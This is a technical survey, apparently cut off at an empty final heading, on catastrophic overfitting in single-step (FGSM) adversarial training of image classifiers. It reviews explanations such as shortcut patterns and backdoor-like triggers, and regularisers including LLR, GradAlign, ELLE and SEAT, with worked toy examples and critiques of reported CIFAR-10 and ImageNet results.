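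Without resets, two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed and ended at about 7.5% under AutoAttack. With them, all four survived and averaged 50.45%, about the same as PGD training with averaged weights (50.49%). But the rule triggered a reset in only one of the four runs. Another run that had collapsed without the rule survived with it, although it was never reset. Pan notes elsewhere that small changes to the code can alter which runs collapse. The main results therefore give direct evidence of a rescue in only one run, which finished at 50.6%. Raising the threshold to 10 points delayed that run's first reset by one epoch, and the run ended at 7.9%. Resetting it at a fixed epoch instead also rescued it, and it ended at 50.0%.

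Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are also compatible with a true failure rate as high as 53%. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, the rule never triggered in the main runs, so the good results there come from the training method, not the rule.

Resetting can't fix plain FGSM, where accuracy reached only 38.3%, about the benchmark's usual result for averaged weights. Pan attributes this to a steady drift that pulls the average along with it. In one experiment with no limits on the number or spacing of resets, the rule triggered 68 resets in 100 epochs. The rule also misses some failures. One collapsed network kept 59% accuracy under PGD-10 on the validation images but had only 26% under PGD-50 on the test set. Pan suggests that the network had memorised the validation distribution, which is puzzling because the validation images aren't used to update the weights.

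### Easy patterns that tempt the network

Weight measurements show where the network goes but not what it begins to rely on. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues approached this by changing the pictures. To every CIFAR-10 picture x of class y they added a faint pattern that depends only on the class:

x̃ = x + β·v(y)

Every entry of v(y) is +1 or −1, and β sets the strength of the pattern. Under ordinary training, the network relied on these patterns and ignored the rest of the picture.

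FGSM training on the original images did not collapse at budgets of 4/255 and 6/255. With the patterns added, the outcome depended on their strength, β, relative to the budget. When β was much smaller than the budget, the network did not rely on the patterns and trained normally. When β was much larger, the patterns alone were enough for robust classification. When β was close to the budget, robust accuracy fell to zero.

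In one setting, with β = 8/255 and a budget of 6/255, the researchers tested the network on pictures with their own class's pattern, no pattern, or another class's pattern. Until about epoch 8, the network used both the pattern and the original picture, as a PGD-trained network did throughout training. After the collapse, it used only the pattern.

They argue that an attack can weaken the pattern enough for the picture's own content to interfere with it, so a robust network must combine the pattern with that content. Combining them makes the loss more curved, which eventually makes FGSM ineffective. With no effective attack left in training, the network can drop the harder features. Curvature also rose under PGD training but then levelled off, and it ended about 100 times higher under FGSM than under PGD.

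As a control, the researchers removed from each picture every component that overlapped with the patterns. No combination of β and budget then caused a collapse, and curvature remained low. This is the best causal evidence among the competing accounts, because the researchers changed only the data. It proves that such patterns can cause a collapse, but not that they cause the one on ordinary CIFAR-10. A second experiment suggests that they do. Removing fine detail from the original pictures raised robust accuracy after FGSM training at 8/255 from 0.0% to 47.0%, close to the 49.7% from PGD training, though the same filter had no effect at 16/255.

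### A backdoor made by the attack itself

In a backdoor attack, someone adds a small pattern, or trigger, to training pictures so that the network gives a chosen answer whenever the trigger appears. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) that FGSM creates something similar by accident. In their account, the perturbations contain a weak pattern for each class, and the collapsed network processes these patterns through a separate pathway.

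The evidence for the trigger is indirect. At a budget of 16/255, perturbations for different classes were easy to tell apart at epoch 5, when the network was stable, and overlapped completely at epoch 20, after the collapse. Zhao and colleagues take the overlap as a sign of the extra pathway, but it seems inconsistent with a trigger that is supposed to identify the class. They answer that the class pattern makes up only a small part of each perturbation.

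They also added a penalty meant to push each perturbation away from its class average, and training no longer collapsed. As printed, the penalty depends on the network only through the signs of the gradient. The derivative of a sign is zero almost everywhere, so this formula provides essentially no gradient for updating the weights. The benefit must come from some detail the formula leaves out, which makes it hard to count as evidence for a trigger.

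More usefully, they found that collapsed networks had some weights far from the typical size in their layer. Adding a penalty that grows steeply once a weight's deviation passes about ten times the typical size kept all three runs stable, with 22.7% accuracy under PGD-50. The same method without the penalty ended at zero. An ordinary penalty on large weights did not prevent the collapse. One epoch of training on clean images could restore a collapsed network, but the collapse tended to return.

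If the collapse and data poisoning have a common cause, a cure for one might work on the other. The researchers tested their weight penalty on "unlearnable" data, in which a hidden pattern for each class stops a network from learning the pictures themselves. With patterns of 4/255, the penalty raised accuracy on clean pictures from 17.5% to 86.7%. At 8/255, accuracy with the penalty was only 46.6%, compared with 86.3% for adversarial training, so the analogy works best when the hidden pattern is weak.

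### Features that classes share

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) propose in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* that the failure happens because the network forgets features shared by several classes, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. For each class, they list how much every feature in the network's last layer contributes to that class's score on perturbed pictures. They then add up the positive cosine similarities between the lists for each pair of classes. The total was 25.6 at the most robust point of PGD training, but only 2.1 after catastrophic overfitting in one-step training.

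This is only a correlation, and the low score could be a result of the collapse. Ordinarily trained networks, which were never robust, also score much lower than robust ones. The accompanying theory doesn't help separate cause from effect. It uses linear class scores and a margin loss, so a full step along the gradient can never lower the loss. The theoretical model therefore has no abnormal examples and can't explain why one-step training fails where multi-step training succeeds.

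### Where the accounts conflict

Much of this fits into one sequence. Easy patterns could lead the network to increase its curvature, the curvature would make FGSM perturbations abnormal, and the network would then lose the shared features that robust classification needs. A backdoor-like trigger would be an easy pattern produced by the attack instead of by the data.

The two explanations differ most on whether the collapse lowers the loss. If the network is taking a shortcut, its loss on FGSM examples should fall when it collapses, as its accuracy on them rises, whereas Pan's drift account predicts almost no change. Measuring the loss along a direct path between weights saved just before and just after the collapse would be a fairer test than using a path that starts from averaged weights. The experiments of Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues favour a shortcut, because random drift alone does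 not explain why a faint class pattern should cause a collapse only when its strength is close to the budget.

If outlier weights are responsible for the false robustness, restoring them alone should repair a collapsed network. Pan ran a similar test, restoring the parts of the network where the change was most concentrated. PGD-10 accuracy rose from 4% to only 13%, compared with 41% before the collapse, which suggests that the change was spread across many weights. But Pan restored whole blocks of weights after plain FGSM training at 8/255, while Zhao and colleagues found individual outliers after training with random starts at 16/255, so the two results may describe different collapses.

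A useful test of the shared-features account would preserve those features and check whether one-step training still fails. Wei and colleagues argue that softened labels preserve them. Pan's plain FGSM runs used softened labels and still collapsed, so at least this way of preserving shared features was not enough to prevent collapse.

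## What is gained by searching for the greatest departure from linearity?

FGSM training can fail because the network learns a loss surface so curved that a step along the gradient no longer raises the loss. In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) proposed penalising that curvature directly. They search for the perturbation at which the loss differs most from its linear approximation, then train the network to reduce that difference. They call the penalty the local linearity regulariser (LLR). If the loss stays nearly linear for all perturbations within the budget, a single gradient step already finds nearly the worst one, so a short search should be enough.

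### The distance from a straight line

Let ℓ(x) be the loss and ∇ℓ(x) the input gradient. The straight-line prediction of the loss at x + δ is ℓ(x) + δᵀ∇ℓ(x), where δᵀ∇ℓ(x) adds up the products of matching entries. The letter g now stands for the error of this prediction:

g(δ; x) = |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δᵀ∇ℓ(x)|

The local linearity measure is the largest error within the budget:

γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of g(δ; x)

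In the two-pixel example, the loss is 1 + 2a + b − k·b² and the prediction is 1 + 2a + b, so g is k·b². It is largest at b = 0.1 and b = −0.1, which gives γ = 0.01k, or 0.15 under mild curvature (k = 15). Raising k lowers the loss that FGSM finds and raises γ by the same amount, so a penalty on γ discourages the curvature that FGSM training would otherwise encourage.

A small γ does not by itself keep the loss low. When k = 0, the loss is a plane and γ is zero, but the loss still rises from 1 to 1.3 within the budget.

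### A bound on the worst case

The change in loss under any perturbation splits into the predicted change and the error of the prediction:

ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) = δᵀ∇ℓ(x) + [ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δᵀ∇ℓ(x)]

The absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values, and g is never larger than γ within the budget. Hence

|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |δᵀ∇ℓ(x)| + g(δ; x) ≤ |δᵀ∇ℓ(x)| + γ(ε, x)

Under an infinity-norm budget, |δᵀ∇ℓ(x)| can reach ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁, the rise that a sign step gives on a linear loss. This makes the worst-case loss at most

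ℓ(x) + ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁ + γ(ε, x)

For the two-pixel example with k = 15, the bound is 1 + 0.3 + 0.15 = 1.45, and the true worst case is about 1.217. The bound is loose because it includes curvature as an increase in the loss, although curvature lowers the loss in this example.

A NeurIPS 2019 reviewer asked why training should minimise an upper bound on the increase in loss instead of the increase itself, as PGD training does. There would be little reason to do so if the search for the worst-case perturbation were exact. But when the search is weak, a network can lower the loss that the search finds by curving the loss surface. Penalising γ discourages this because the curvature raises γ. This advantage depends on how well the search for γ works. That search returns a lower bound on γ, just as PGD returns a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so LLR training does not produce a certificate of robustness.

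### Why γ alone can be enough for cross-entropy

For cross-entropy, a steep slope tends to come with curvature. Suppose that the class scores change linearly with the input, and that δ changes each score zᵢ by Δzᵢ. Let m be the average of these changes, weighted by the probabilities pᵢ. The predicted change in loss is then

δᵀ∇ℓ(x) = m − Δz_y

and, to second order, the error of the prediction is

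½ Σᵢ pᵢ(Δzᵢ − m)²

This is half the variance of the score changes. One term of the sum is p_y(Δz_y − m)², so p_y times the squared slope term cannot exceed the variance, which is at most 2γ. It follows that

|δᵀ∇ℓ(x)| ≤ √(2γ / p_y)

Intuitively, a perturbation raises the loss only by changing the scores unequally, and unequal changes make cross-entropy depart from linearity. The full statement by Qin and colleagues adds to γ the error of the second-order approximation.

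For example, suppose an image has p_y = 0.9 and γ = 0.1. The clean loss is 0.105 and the slope term is at most 0.47, so the worst-case loss is at most about 0.68. This is just under log 2 (0.69), so no allowed perturbation could change the label if the approximation were exact. At p_y = 0.8 the same sum is 0.82, which exceeds log 2, so the bound no longer guarantees that the label stays the same.

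The approximation error is the weak point because it includes any curvature in the network itself. In principle, that curvature could cancel the curvature of cross-entropy and leave a steep, linear loss with γ near zero. Qin and colleagues also point out that no such bound exists for losses in general, and it fails for the plane in the two-pixel example.

### One step of LLR training

Averaged over the training pictures, LLR minimises

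ℓ(x) + λγ(ε, x) + μ|δ_LLRᵀ∇ℓ(x)|

Here δ_LLR is the perturbation with the highest g, and λ and μ set the strength of the two penalties. The training loss itself is the clean one. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) instead adds gradient penalties to FGSM training. A step of LLR training runs as follows:

1. Compute the clean loss and its input gradient ∇ℓ(x).
2. Draw each entry of δ at random between −ε and ε.
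3. Compute the gradient of g with respect to δ.
4. Move δ in the direction that raises g, and clip it to the budget.
5. Repeat from 3 until the chosen number of steps is complete.
6. Compute both penalties at the final δ and update the weights.

The published pseudocode subtracts the step in 4, which is the convention for minimising, but the search has to raise g.

The gradient in 3 is ∇ℓ(x + δ) − ∇ℓ(x) where the loss lies above the straight line, and the negative of this where the loss lies below it. The gradient at x is already available, so each search step takes one ordinary pass. At δ = 0, g is zero and the two loss gradients cancel, so the gradient of g is also zero and a search starting there would never move. LLR therefore needs a random start, as the TRADES search does.

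Qin and colleagues search with Adam, an optimiser that divides each entry's step by the recent size of its gradient. Its first step moves every value by about the full step size, which is 0.1. At a budget of 8/255 the allowed range is only 0.063 wide, so clipping leaves practically every value at one of its limits. The search therefore begins much like one with large sign steps.

The weight update takes more computation. Both penalties contain ∇ℓ(x), which depends on the weights, so the update needs the rate at which the input gradient changes with each weight. Computing this requires differentiating through a backward pass, which is called double backpropagation. According to *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting* (Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues, 2024), methods that need double backpropagation take about three times as long per epoch as FGSM training.

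Double backpropagation also works poorly with ReLUs. The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, and the update does not reflect how these kinks bend the loss. Qin and colleagues replaced ReLUs with softplus units, log(1 + exp(v)), which have a similar shape but a gradually changing slope. For batch normalisation, they used the clean batch's averages for the perturbed images too, so that a change in those averages would not count as non-linearity.

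### Two searches, two different perturbations

The perturbation that departs most from the straight line does not necessarily raise the loss. In the two-pixel example, g does not depend on a, so the LLR search leaves the first pixel at its random starting value. It moves the second pixel to the limit on the side of zero where that pixel started. The table shows two such runs for k = 15, both starting with a = 0.05.

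| Perturbation | (a, b) | Loss | g | Slope term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest loss | (0.1, 0.033) | 1.217 | 0.017 | 0.233 |
| FGSM | (0.1, 0.1) | 1.15 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| LLR, start with b above 0 | (0.05, 0.1) | 1.05 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| LLR, start with b below 0 | (0.05, −0.1) | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0 |

From about 81% of random starts, the LLR search ends at a point where the loss is below its clean value of 1. The curvature penalty still works there, because g counts departures from the straight line in either direction. But when the loss lies below the line, training can reduce g by raising the loss at that point, so it also needs something that makes the line less steep.

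The slope penalty is supposed to do this, but the argument has a gap. The bound must hold for every perturbation in the budget, whereas LLR penalises the slope term only at δ_LLR. Another reviewer for NeurIPS objected that the logic of this choice was unclear and suggested the Euclidean norm of the gradient instead. For an infinity-norm budget, the bound requires ε‖∇ℓ‖₁, which is 0.3 in this example. The slope penalty averages only 0.125 over random starts, and it is zero in the last row of the table. With λ = μ = 1, the two penalties in that row add up to 0.15, less than the true rise of 0.217. Even with an exact search for γ, the LLR objective is not always an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

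With thousands of input values, the shortfall could be much larger. If the signs of δ_LLR were independent of the gradient's signs, and the gradient entries were normally distributed, the slope penalty on a CIFAR-10 image would average about 1/55 of ε‖∇ℓ‖₁.

The signs are probably related, however. With two classes and linear scores, the loss depends only on the difference between the scores, and g grows as that difference moves in either direction. The search then ends at ±ε·sign(∇ℓ), where the slope term is the full ε‖∇ℓ‖₁. For real networks, *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018), which introduced the related method CURE, reports that the average cosine between the input gradient and the direction of sharpest curvature rose from 0.43 to 0.90 after adversarial fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. The gap in the proof may therefore matter less in practice than the toy example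 suggests. Qin and colleagues do not report how close their slope penalty came to ε‖∇ℓ‖₁.

### From one search step to sixteen

The case for penalising γ began with an observation about ordinary adversarial training. Qin and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with PGD searches of five lengths. They estimated γ on the training images with a separate 50-step search. They measured robust accuracy with their strongest attack, Multi-Targeted, which runs a targeted search for every wrong class, with 200 steps from each of 20 random starts.

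| PGD steps in training | Typical size of γ | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 10 | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 87.7% | 45.9% |
| 8 | 0.1 | 87.2% | 46.0% |
| 16 | 0.1 | 86.8% | 46.1% |

An error of 10 is very large, since the loss is only 2.3 when a network guesses evenly among ten classes. When the number of steps rose from two to four, γ fell about a hundredfold and the network became robust. Going from four steps to 16 gained 0.2 points, less than the sampling error on 10,000 test images.

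These runs show only that low γ and robustness appear together. Qin and colleagues ran a better test by changing γ directly, training with the γ penalty alone (μ = 0). With two search steps, this network had 44.5% robust accuracy, whereas two-step adversarial training again gave 0.0%. The penalty-trained network's γ values on test pictures resembled those from 20-step adversarial training. With one search step, the γ penalty gave only 1.6% robust accuracy.

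So the penalty can prevent gradient masking when the search is too short for ordinary adversarial training. It is less clear whether the penalty saves computation on CIFAR-10. Four-step adversarial training reached 45.9% on a slightly wider network and needs only five passes per training step, with no double backpropagation. However, the two-step LLR network had higher clean accuracy, at 90.5% compared with 87.7%.

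*Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (2021) concludes from experiments on a simple network that high local linearity of the loss may be sufficient to prevent the collapse but is not necessary.

### CIFAR-10 under stronger attacks

For their main CIFAR-10 comparison, Qin and colleagues retrained several methods on the same 40-layer network with softplus units. Their weakest attack, FGSM-20, takes 20 small gradient-sign steps, although FGSM usually refers to a single-step attack. The Untargeted attack is an ordinary margin search that takes 200 steps from each of 20 starting points.

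| Training | Clean | FGSM-20 | Untargeted | Multi-Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.3% | 57.9% | 55.3% | 49.8% |
| TRADES | 88.1% | 53.0% | 51.7% | 50.5% |
| CURE | 84.5% | 49.4% | 47.7% | 45.5% |
| LLR | 86.3% | 56.4% | 55.0% | 52.8% |

LLR did best under the strongest attack, but the LLR network was trained with 15 search steps, so the result is not evidence for short searches. Every network in the table used softplus, so it does not explain the lead. Softplus did help adversarial training, which with ReLUs reached only 46.9% under the same attack.

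Qin and colleagues emphasise that LLR lost only 2.1 points of accuracy when they replaced the Untargeted attack with the stronger Multi-Targeted one. Adversarial training lost 5.5, which they take as a possible sign of masking. But TRADES lost only 1.1 points between the same two attacks, and the network published by Mądry and colleagues lost 1.4. So a small drop is not unique to LLR, and the large drop in adversarial training may come from how Qin and colleagues retrained their baseline.

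The lead over TRADES is also doubtful. A NeurIPS reviewer noticed that the retrained TRADES networks had unusually high clean accuracy and suspected that their settings did not favour robustness. The published TRADES network, which has a different shape, reached 52.6% under the Multi-Targeted attack, only 0.2 points below LLR.

Independent testing supports the robust accuracy reported for LLR. Of the 49 models Croce and Hein tested, the LLR network was the only one whose published robust accuracy AutoAttack did not lower. It kept 52.84%, against a reported 52.81%. The original evaluation had been unusually thorough, with 180 runs of 200 steps for each image. The gradient-free Square Attack left 60.0% accuracy, so it was weaker than each of the gradient-based attacks, whereas gradient masking would produce the opposite result. TRADES had 53.08% under AutoAttack at almost the same budget, so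 the two methods were about equal.

In a copy of the RobustBench leaderboard from April 2026, the LLR network ranks 69th and TRADES 67th. The top entry has 73.71%, but it uses a much larger network and 300 million synthetic training images, so the ranking is a poor way to compare training methods.

### Speed and budget on ImageNet

Qin and colleagues used ImageNet and a 152-layer residual network to argue that LLR training takes less computation. They compared LLR with adversarial training and with a "denoising" network, which adds blocks that reduce noise in the network's internal features and is also trained on PGD. The robust accuracies are for the Untargeted attack.

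| Budget | Training | Search steps | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | Adversarial training | 30 | 69.2% | 39.7% |
| 4/255 | Denoising | 30 | 69.7% | 38.9% |
| 4/255 | LLR | 2 | 72.7% | 47.0% |
| 16/255 | Adversarial training | 30 | 64.1% | 6.3% |
| 16/255 | Denoising | 30 | 66.8% | 7.5% |
| 16/255 | LLR | 10 | 51.2% | 6.1% |

At 4/255, LLR training took 7 hours on 128 of Google's TPU v3 cores, and adversarial training took 36 hours. LLR training was only about five times faster, even though its search used 2 steps instead of 30. A 30-step search needs 31 passes per training step, so 7 hours corresponds to about six passes per training step. Two of these are search steps, and the rest would go on the clean gradient and the double backpropagation.

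The test covered only the first 1,000 images, so each accuracy at 4/255 has a sampling error of about 1.6 points, well below the 7.3-point lead. Qin and colleagues left out the Multi-Targeted attack, which would have had to loop over 1,000 classes and could have taken several days on 50 GPUs. That attack lowered every result on CIFAR-10, so 47.0% is probably an overestimate.

On ImageNet, most of the lead over adversarial training came from the slope penalty. With the γ penalty alone, robust accuracy was 41.3%, and the 1.6-point gain over adversarial training was within the sampling error. On CIFAR-10, the slope penalty added less than two points. The ImageNet result is therefore better evidence for combining the two penalties than for linearity alone.

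The 30-step baseline may also have used more computation than necessary at this budget. In *Smooth Adversarial Training*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) trained a smaller 50-layer network on ImageNet at 4/255 with a one-step search. It had 33.0% accuracy under a 200-step attack, and a second search step added only 0.6 points. Replacing the ReLUs with a sharper version of softplus raised accuracy to 38.7%, and using SiLU, another smooth unit, raised it to 42.3%. One-step training took about 1.5 times as long as ordinary training. The networks and attacks differ too much for a direct comparison with LLR, but a fair estimate of how much computation LLR saves would need a baseline with a short search and smooth units. Xie and colleagues also reached 58.6% with a larger network, 11.6 points above the best earlier result.

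At 16/255, LLR did not improve robustness and had much lower clean accuracy. Qin and colleagues argue that this budget is too large for the label to stay valid. In one picture of a bobsled, the attack erased the curb beside the track and added faint shapes to the white background. Linearity is also harder to maintain over a larger region. In the two-pixel example, γ equals k·ε², so quadrupling the budget multiplies γ by 16 but the slope term by only 4. The training schedule may also have contributed. The published schedule would raise the budget from 0 to 16/255 over 90 epochs, but training stops after 55, when the budget would be only about 10/255.

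In a later comparison of single-step methods, Abad Rocamora and colleagues retrained LLR on CIFAR-10 with a smaller, 18-layer network and a short schedule. Training did not collapse, but accuracy under AutoAttack was 42.2% at 8/255 and 16.9% at 16/255, compared with 47.0% and 24.8% for ten-step PGD training. At 16/255, LLR's clean accuracy averaged 42.8% but varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 9.6 points.

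## Can non-linearity be measured without a search?

LLR's penalty on γ needs both a search and double backpropagation. An approach that takes less computation picks one nearby point, by a fixed rule or at random, and measures how much the loss or its gradient changes from the original input to that point. These measures are easy to compute by hand in the two-pixel example, where the loss is 1 + 2a + b − k·b². The gradient at (a, b) is (2, 1 − 2kb), so only its second entry changes.

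### A short way along the gradient

CURE, the method that *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* introduced, compares the gradient at x with the gradient a short way off. *The Dark Side* (2022), a paper on machine learning for chip design, writes the penalty as

R = ‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖₂²

where z is a direction derived from the gradient at x and h is a small distance. The difference between the two gradients is roughly h·Hz, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. R is therefore large when the slope changes quickly along z.

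Using the gradient itself for z corresponds to the Euclidean norm, and using its signs corresponds to the infinity norm. In the two-pixel example, with z scaled to length 1, the gradient direction gives R = 0.8k²h² and the sign direction gives 2k²h². The sign direction gives a larger value because it moves the second pixel further, and all the curvature is in that pixel. CURE uses the Euclidean distance between the gradients for either choice of z.

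CURE adds R to the ordinary loss and does not train on perturbed images. It needs two input gradients, which require two passes, and the weight update has to differentiate through them.

Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, cite a lemma that explains why lower curvature should help. Take a two-class network that changes its answer when a score rises to zero. For some picture the score is −c, its gradient has length G, and its sharpest upward curvature in any direction is ν. If a quadratic describes the score well, the smallest Euclidean perturbation that changes the answer has a length of at least

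(G/ν)·(√(1 + 2νc/G²) − 1)

With G = c = 1, this is almost 1 when ν is close to zero, 0.73 when ν = 1 and 0.5 when ν = 4. Upward curvature brings the boundary closer, but CURE also penalises downward curvature, such as that of the two-pixel loss.

CURE's inventors call its results comparable to adversarial training. In Qin and colleagues' tests with a stronger attack, it came about four points short.

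Singla and colleagues reduced curvature without measuring it, by changing the network's activation function. In a two-layer network, the Hessian of the score depends directly on the activation function's second derivative. When they replaced ReLU with the gently curved SiLU in ten-step adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images shrank from 33.2 to 7.2 points. Final test accuracy barely changed, from 49.3% to 48.9%, so the gap narrowed because the network fitted its training images less closely. On CIFAR-100, final robust accuracy rose from 18.8% to 24.3%, but the ReLU network had reached 25.9% at its best point during training.

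### A random point and an angle

GradAlign measures the angle between two gradients. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed it in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* as an addition to FGSM training. The penalty is

1 − cos(∇L(x), ∇L(x + η))

with each entry of η drawn at random between −ε and ε. The infinity norm thus defines the region from which the point comes, while the comparison uses an ordinary Euclidean angle.

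Suppose the random draw in the two-pixel example is (0.1, 0.1), the corner that FGSM picks. The gradient at x is (2, 1). Under mild curvature (k = 15), the gradient at the corner is (2, −2), and the cosine between the two gradients is 0.32. Under strong curvature (k = 40), the gradient there is (2, −7), and the cosine is −0.18, which means the gradients are more than 90 degrees apart.

GradAlign's measure depends only on the direction of the gradients. Doubling every gradient quadruples CURE's penalty but leaves GradAlign's unchanged, so a network can't lower GradAlign's penalty merely by shrinking its gradients. For the same reason, GradAlign does not detect curvature along the gradient. For example, the loss 1 + u − 1.5u², with u = 2a + b, has a gradient that is always a multiple of (2, 1). The multiplier stays positive throughout the budget, so the cosine is 1 everywhere although γ is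 0.135. This omission is harmless for FGSM because the loss still rises all the way to the corner.

Using the angle between gradients to protect FGSM creates a mismatch, because FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient entries. The gradients (3, 0.1) and (0.1, 3) have a cosine of 0.07, yet they produce the same FGSM step. Conversely, flipping the sign of a tiny gradient entry barely changes the cosine but moves the FGSM point to another corner of the infinity-norm ball.

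Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that GradAlign prevented catastrophic overfitting on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers, including at larger budgets, and narrowed the gap to PGD-10 training. Their results are averages over five runs without early stopping. The penalty is slow to compute because it needs double backpropagation. Li and Yu (2022), in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, measured 3.3 minutes per epoch with GradAlign and 1.3 with plain FGSM.

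*Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that aligning the network's class scores instead of its gradients halves the training time and gives better results. It also reports that training with only random noise on the images, without any alignment, still avoids the collapse. If that holds generally, some of GradAlign's benefit may come from the noise it introduces and not from the angle it measures.

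The protection also has limits. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) trained a model with GradAlign on PathMNIST, a set of small colour images of colorectal tissue in nine classes. The model's accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.8%. They tried five penalty weights, and the best run reached only 8.7% accuracy under PGD-10.

### Loss values without gradients

ELLE, from Abad Rocamora and colleagues, avoids double backpropagation by comparing loss values only. It draws two random points x_a and x_b from the infinity-norm box around x, and a random fraction t between 0 and 1. It then takes the point x_c that lies that fraction of the way from x_a to x_b. The penalty is

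[L(x_c) − (1 − t)·L(x_a) − t·L(x_b)]²

If the loss is linear between the other two points, its value at x_c equals the weighted average of its values at those points, so the penalty is zero. The penalty compares scalars, so it needs no norm. It requires three extra forward passes, which can run together as one batch of triple size, followed by ordinary backpropagation. Because it compares points on either side of a ReLU's kink, it can detect bending that second derivatives miss.

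For the two-pixel loss, the linear terms cancel and the bracket becomes k·t(1 − t)(b_a − b_b)², where b_a and b_b are the second-pixel values at the two random points. Its maximum is 0.01k, exactly γ, which it reaches when the two points lie at opposite limits and x_c lies halfway between them. Its average over random draws is only one ninth of γ. The squared bracket averages about 0.0008 for k = 15, which helps explain why the penalty needs a weight in the thousands.

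Such large weights are hard to use reliably. Teymourian and colleagues saw the penalty reach about 10²⁰ on wide residual networks, where it caused numerical overflow and ruined training. On smaller networks, the best weight depended on the dataset. PGD-10 accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 45.1% to 39.5% as the weight rose from 1,000 to 20,000, while accuracy on PathMNIST was highest at 16,000.

### One gap at the FGSM corner

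Li and Yu measure the same gap between the loss and its straight-line prediction that LLR searches for, but only at a single FGSM-type point. In the two-pixel example, the gap happens to reach its maximum at the FGSM corner, so one evaluation gives γ exactly. Their method, SEAT, adds half of this gap to the training loss. Its one-step attack also tries to increase the gap, along with a margin between the class scores. A variant keeps the training loss from falling below a set level.

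An epoch took 1.5 minutes, barely more than plain FGSM, which is surprisingly fast for a penalty that contains the input gradient. With the floor on the loss, SEAT reached 50.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts, compared with 49.0% for TRADES. Under AutoAttack, a stronger test, SEAT fell slightly behind, with 45.8% to TRADES's 46.4%.

Li and Yu put SEAT's computation at 3% of that for ten-step training. The figure is low largely because SEAT trained for 30 epochs and TRADES for 100. Per epoch, the ratio is about 11%.

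Their theory is weaker than their results because its bound on the departure from linearity assumes that the higher-order terms are negligible, even though the departure consists of those terms.

### What random points miss

The table gives the values of these measures on the two-pixel example. For the cosines, lower means more curved.

| Measure | k = 15 | k = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| γ, from a full search | 0.15 | 0.40 |
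| Gap at the FGSM corner | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| ELLE's gap before squaring, average draw | 0.017 | 0.044 |
| GradAlign's cosine, average draw | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| GradAlign's cosine at the FGSM corner | 0.32 | −0.18 |

Random draws understate the curvature because most of them are closer to b = 0 than the corners are. The effect is modest with two pixels but can be very large with thousands.

Suppose the loss bends only along the unit vector u, so that the gap at δ is proportional to (u·δ)². Within the infinity-norm budget, the maximum of u·δ is ε‖u‖₁, and a search for γ would move toward the δ that attains it. At a random point, the average of (u·δ)² is ε²/3, whatever u is. The largest gap is therefore 3‖u‖₁² times the average gap. If u is spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, this factor is 9,216, and for ELLE's gap it is three times as large.

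Random steps in a high-dimensional input space are nearly perpendicular to any given direction, including the one an attack would take, so they measure little of the non-linearity along it. A large penalty weight can compensate for the small measurements, but it also magnifies harmless curvature. With ELLE, if the loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others, the contributions also partly cancel, which doesn't happen when gradients are compared.

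This matters less if the curvature appears in every direction, and Teymourian and colleagues have some evidence that it does. In healthy networks, the cosine was usually higher at random points than along the attack direction, as expected from the calculation. When FGSM training collapsed, both fell to about zero. Random sampling can evidently detect this kind of collapse, though it could still miss curvature confined to fewer directions.

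Measuring at a fixed corner avoids the dilution but can miss non-linearity along the way, because the loss may depart from the straight line halfway to the corner and return to it at the end.

### Robust at one size of perturbation

Collapsed networks behave much like this. Teymourian and colleagues took a CIFAR-10 network that had collapsed during plain FGSM training at 8/255 and attacked it with FGSM steps of other sizes. The second row of the table shows a network trained with their method, SORA.

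| Training | FGSM at 3/255 | 5/255 | 9/255 | 13/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 38.2% | 91.3% | 58.1% | 49.3% |
| SORA | 69.4% | 64.0% | 51.8% | 40.4% |

A larger permitted change should be at least as harmful as a smaller one, and for the SORA network it was. But the collapsed network was far more accurate after a step of 5/255 than after one of 3/255. Even steps *against* the gradient, which should lower the loss, could harm a collapsed network. Its accuracy dropped sharply at 6/255 but stayed high at 2/255.

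The researchers call this Epsilon Overfitting. They argue that when training perturbations all have the same, fairly large size and vary little in direction, the network learns to lower its loss only in the small regions those perturbations reach. With a larger training budget, FGSM accuracy peaked at larger steps, which fits the argument.

The two-pixel example with k = 40 has the same shape. Along the FGSM direction both pixels change by the same amount s, and the loss is 1 + 3s − 40s². It peaks at s = 0.0375 and then falls, so a step shorter than the full 0.1 would have been a better attack.

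Epsilon Overfitting is less complete as an explanation of why collapse begins. The multi-step perturbations that Andriushchenko and Flammarion moved to the corners also had a fixed size, but they caused no collapse. A fixed size seems dangerous only when the direction is also poor.

### Two gradients that training already has

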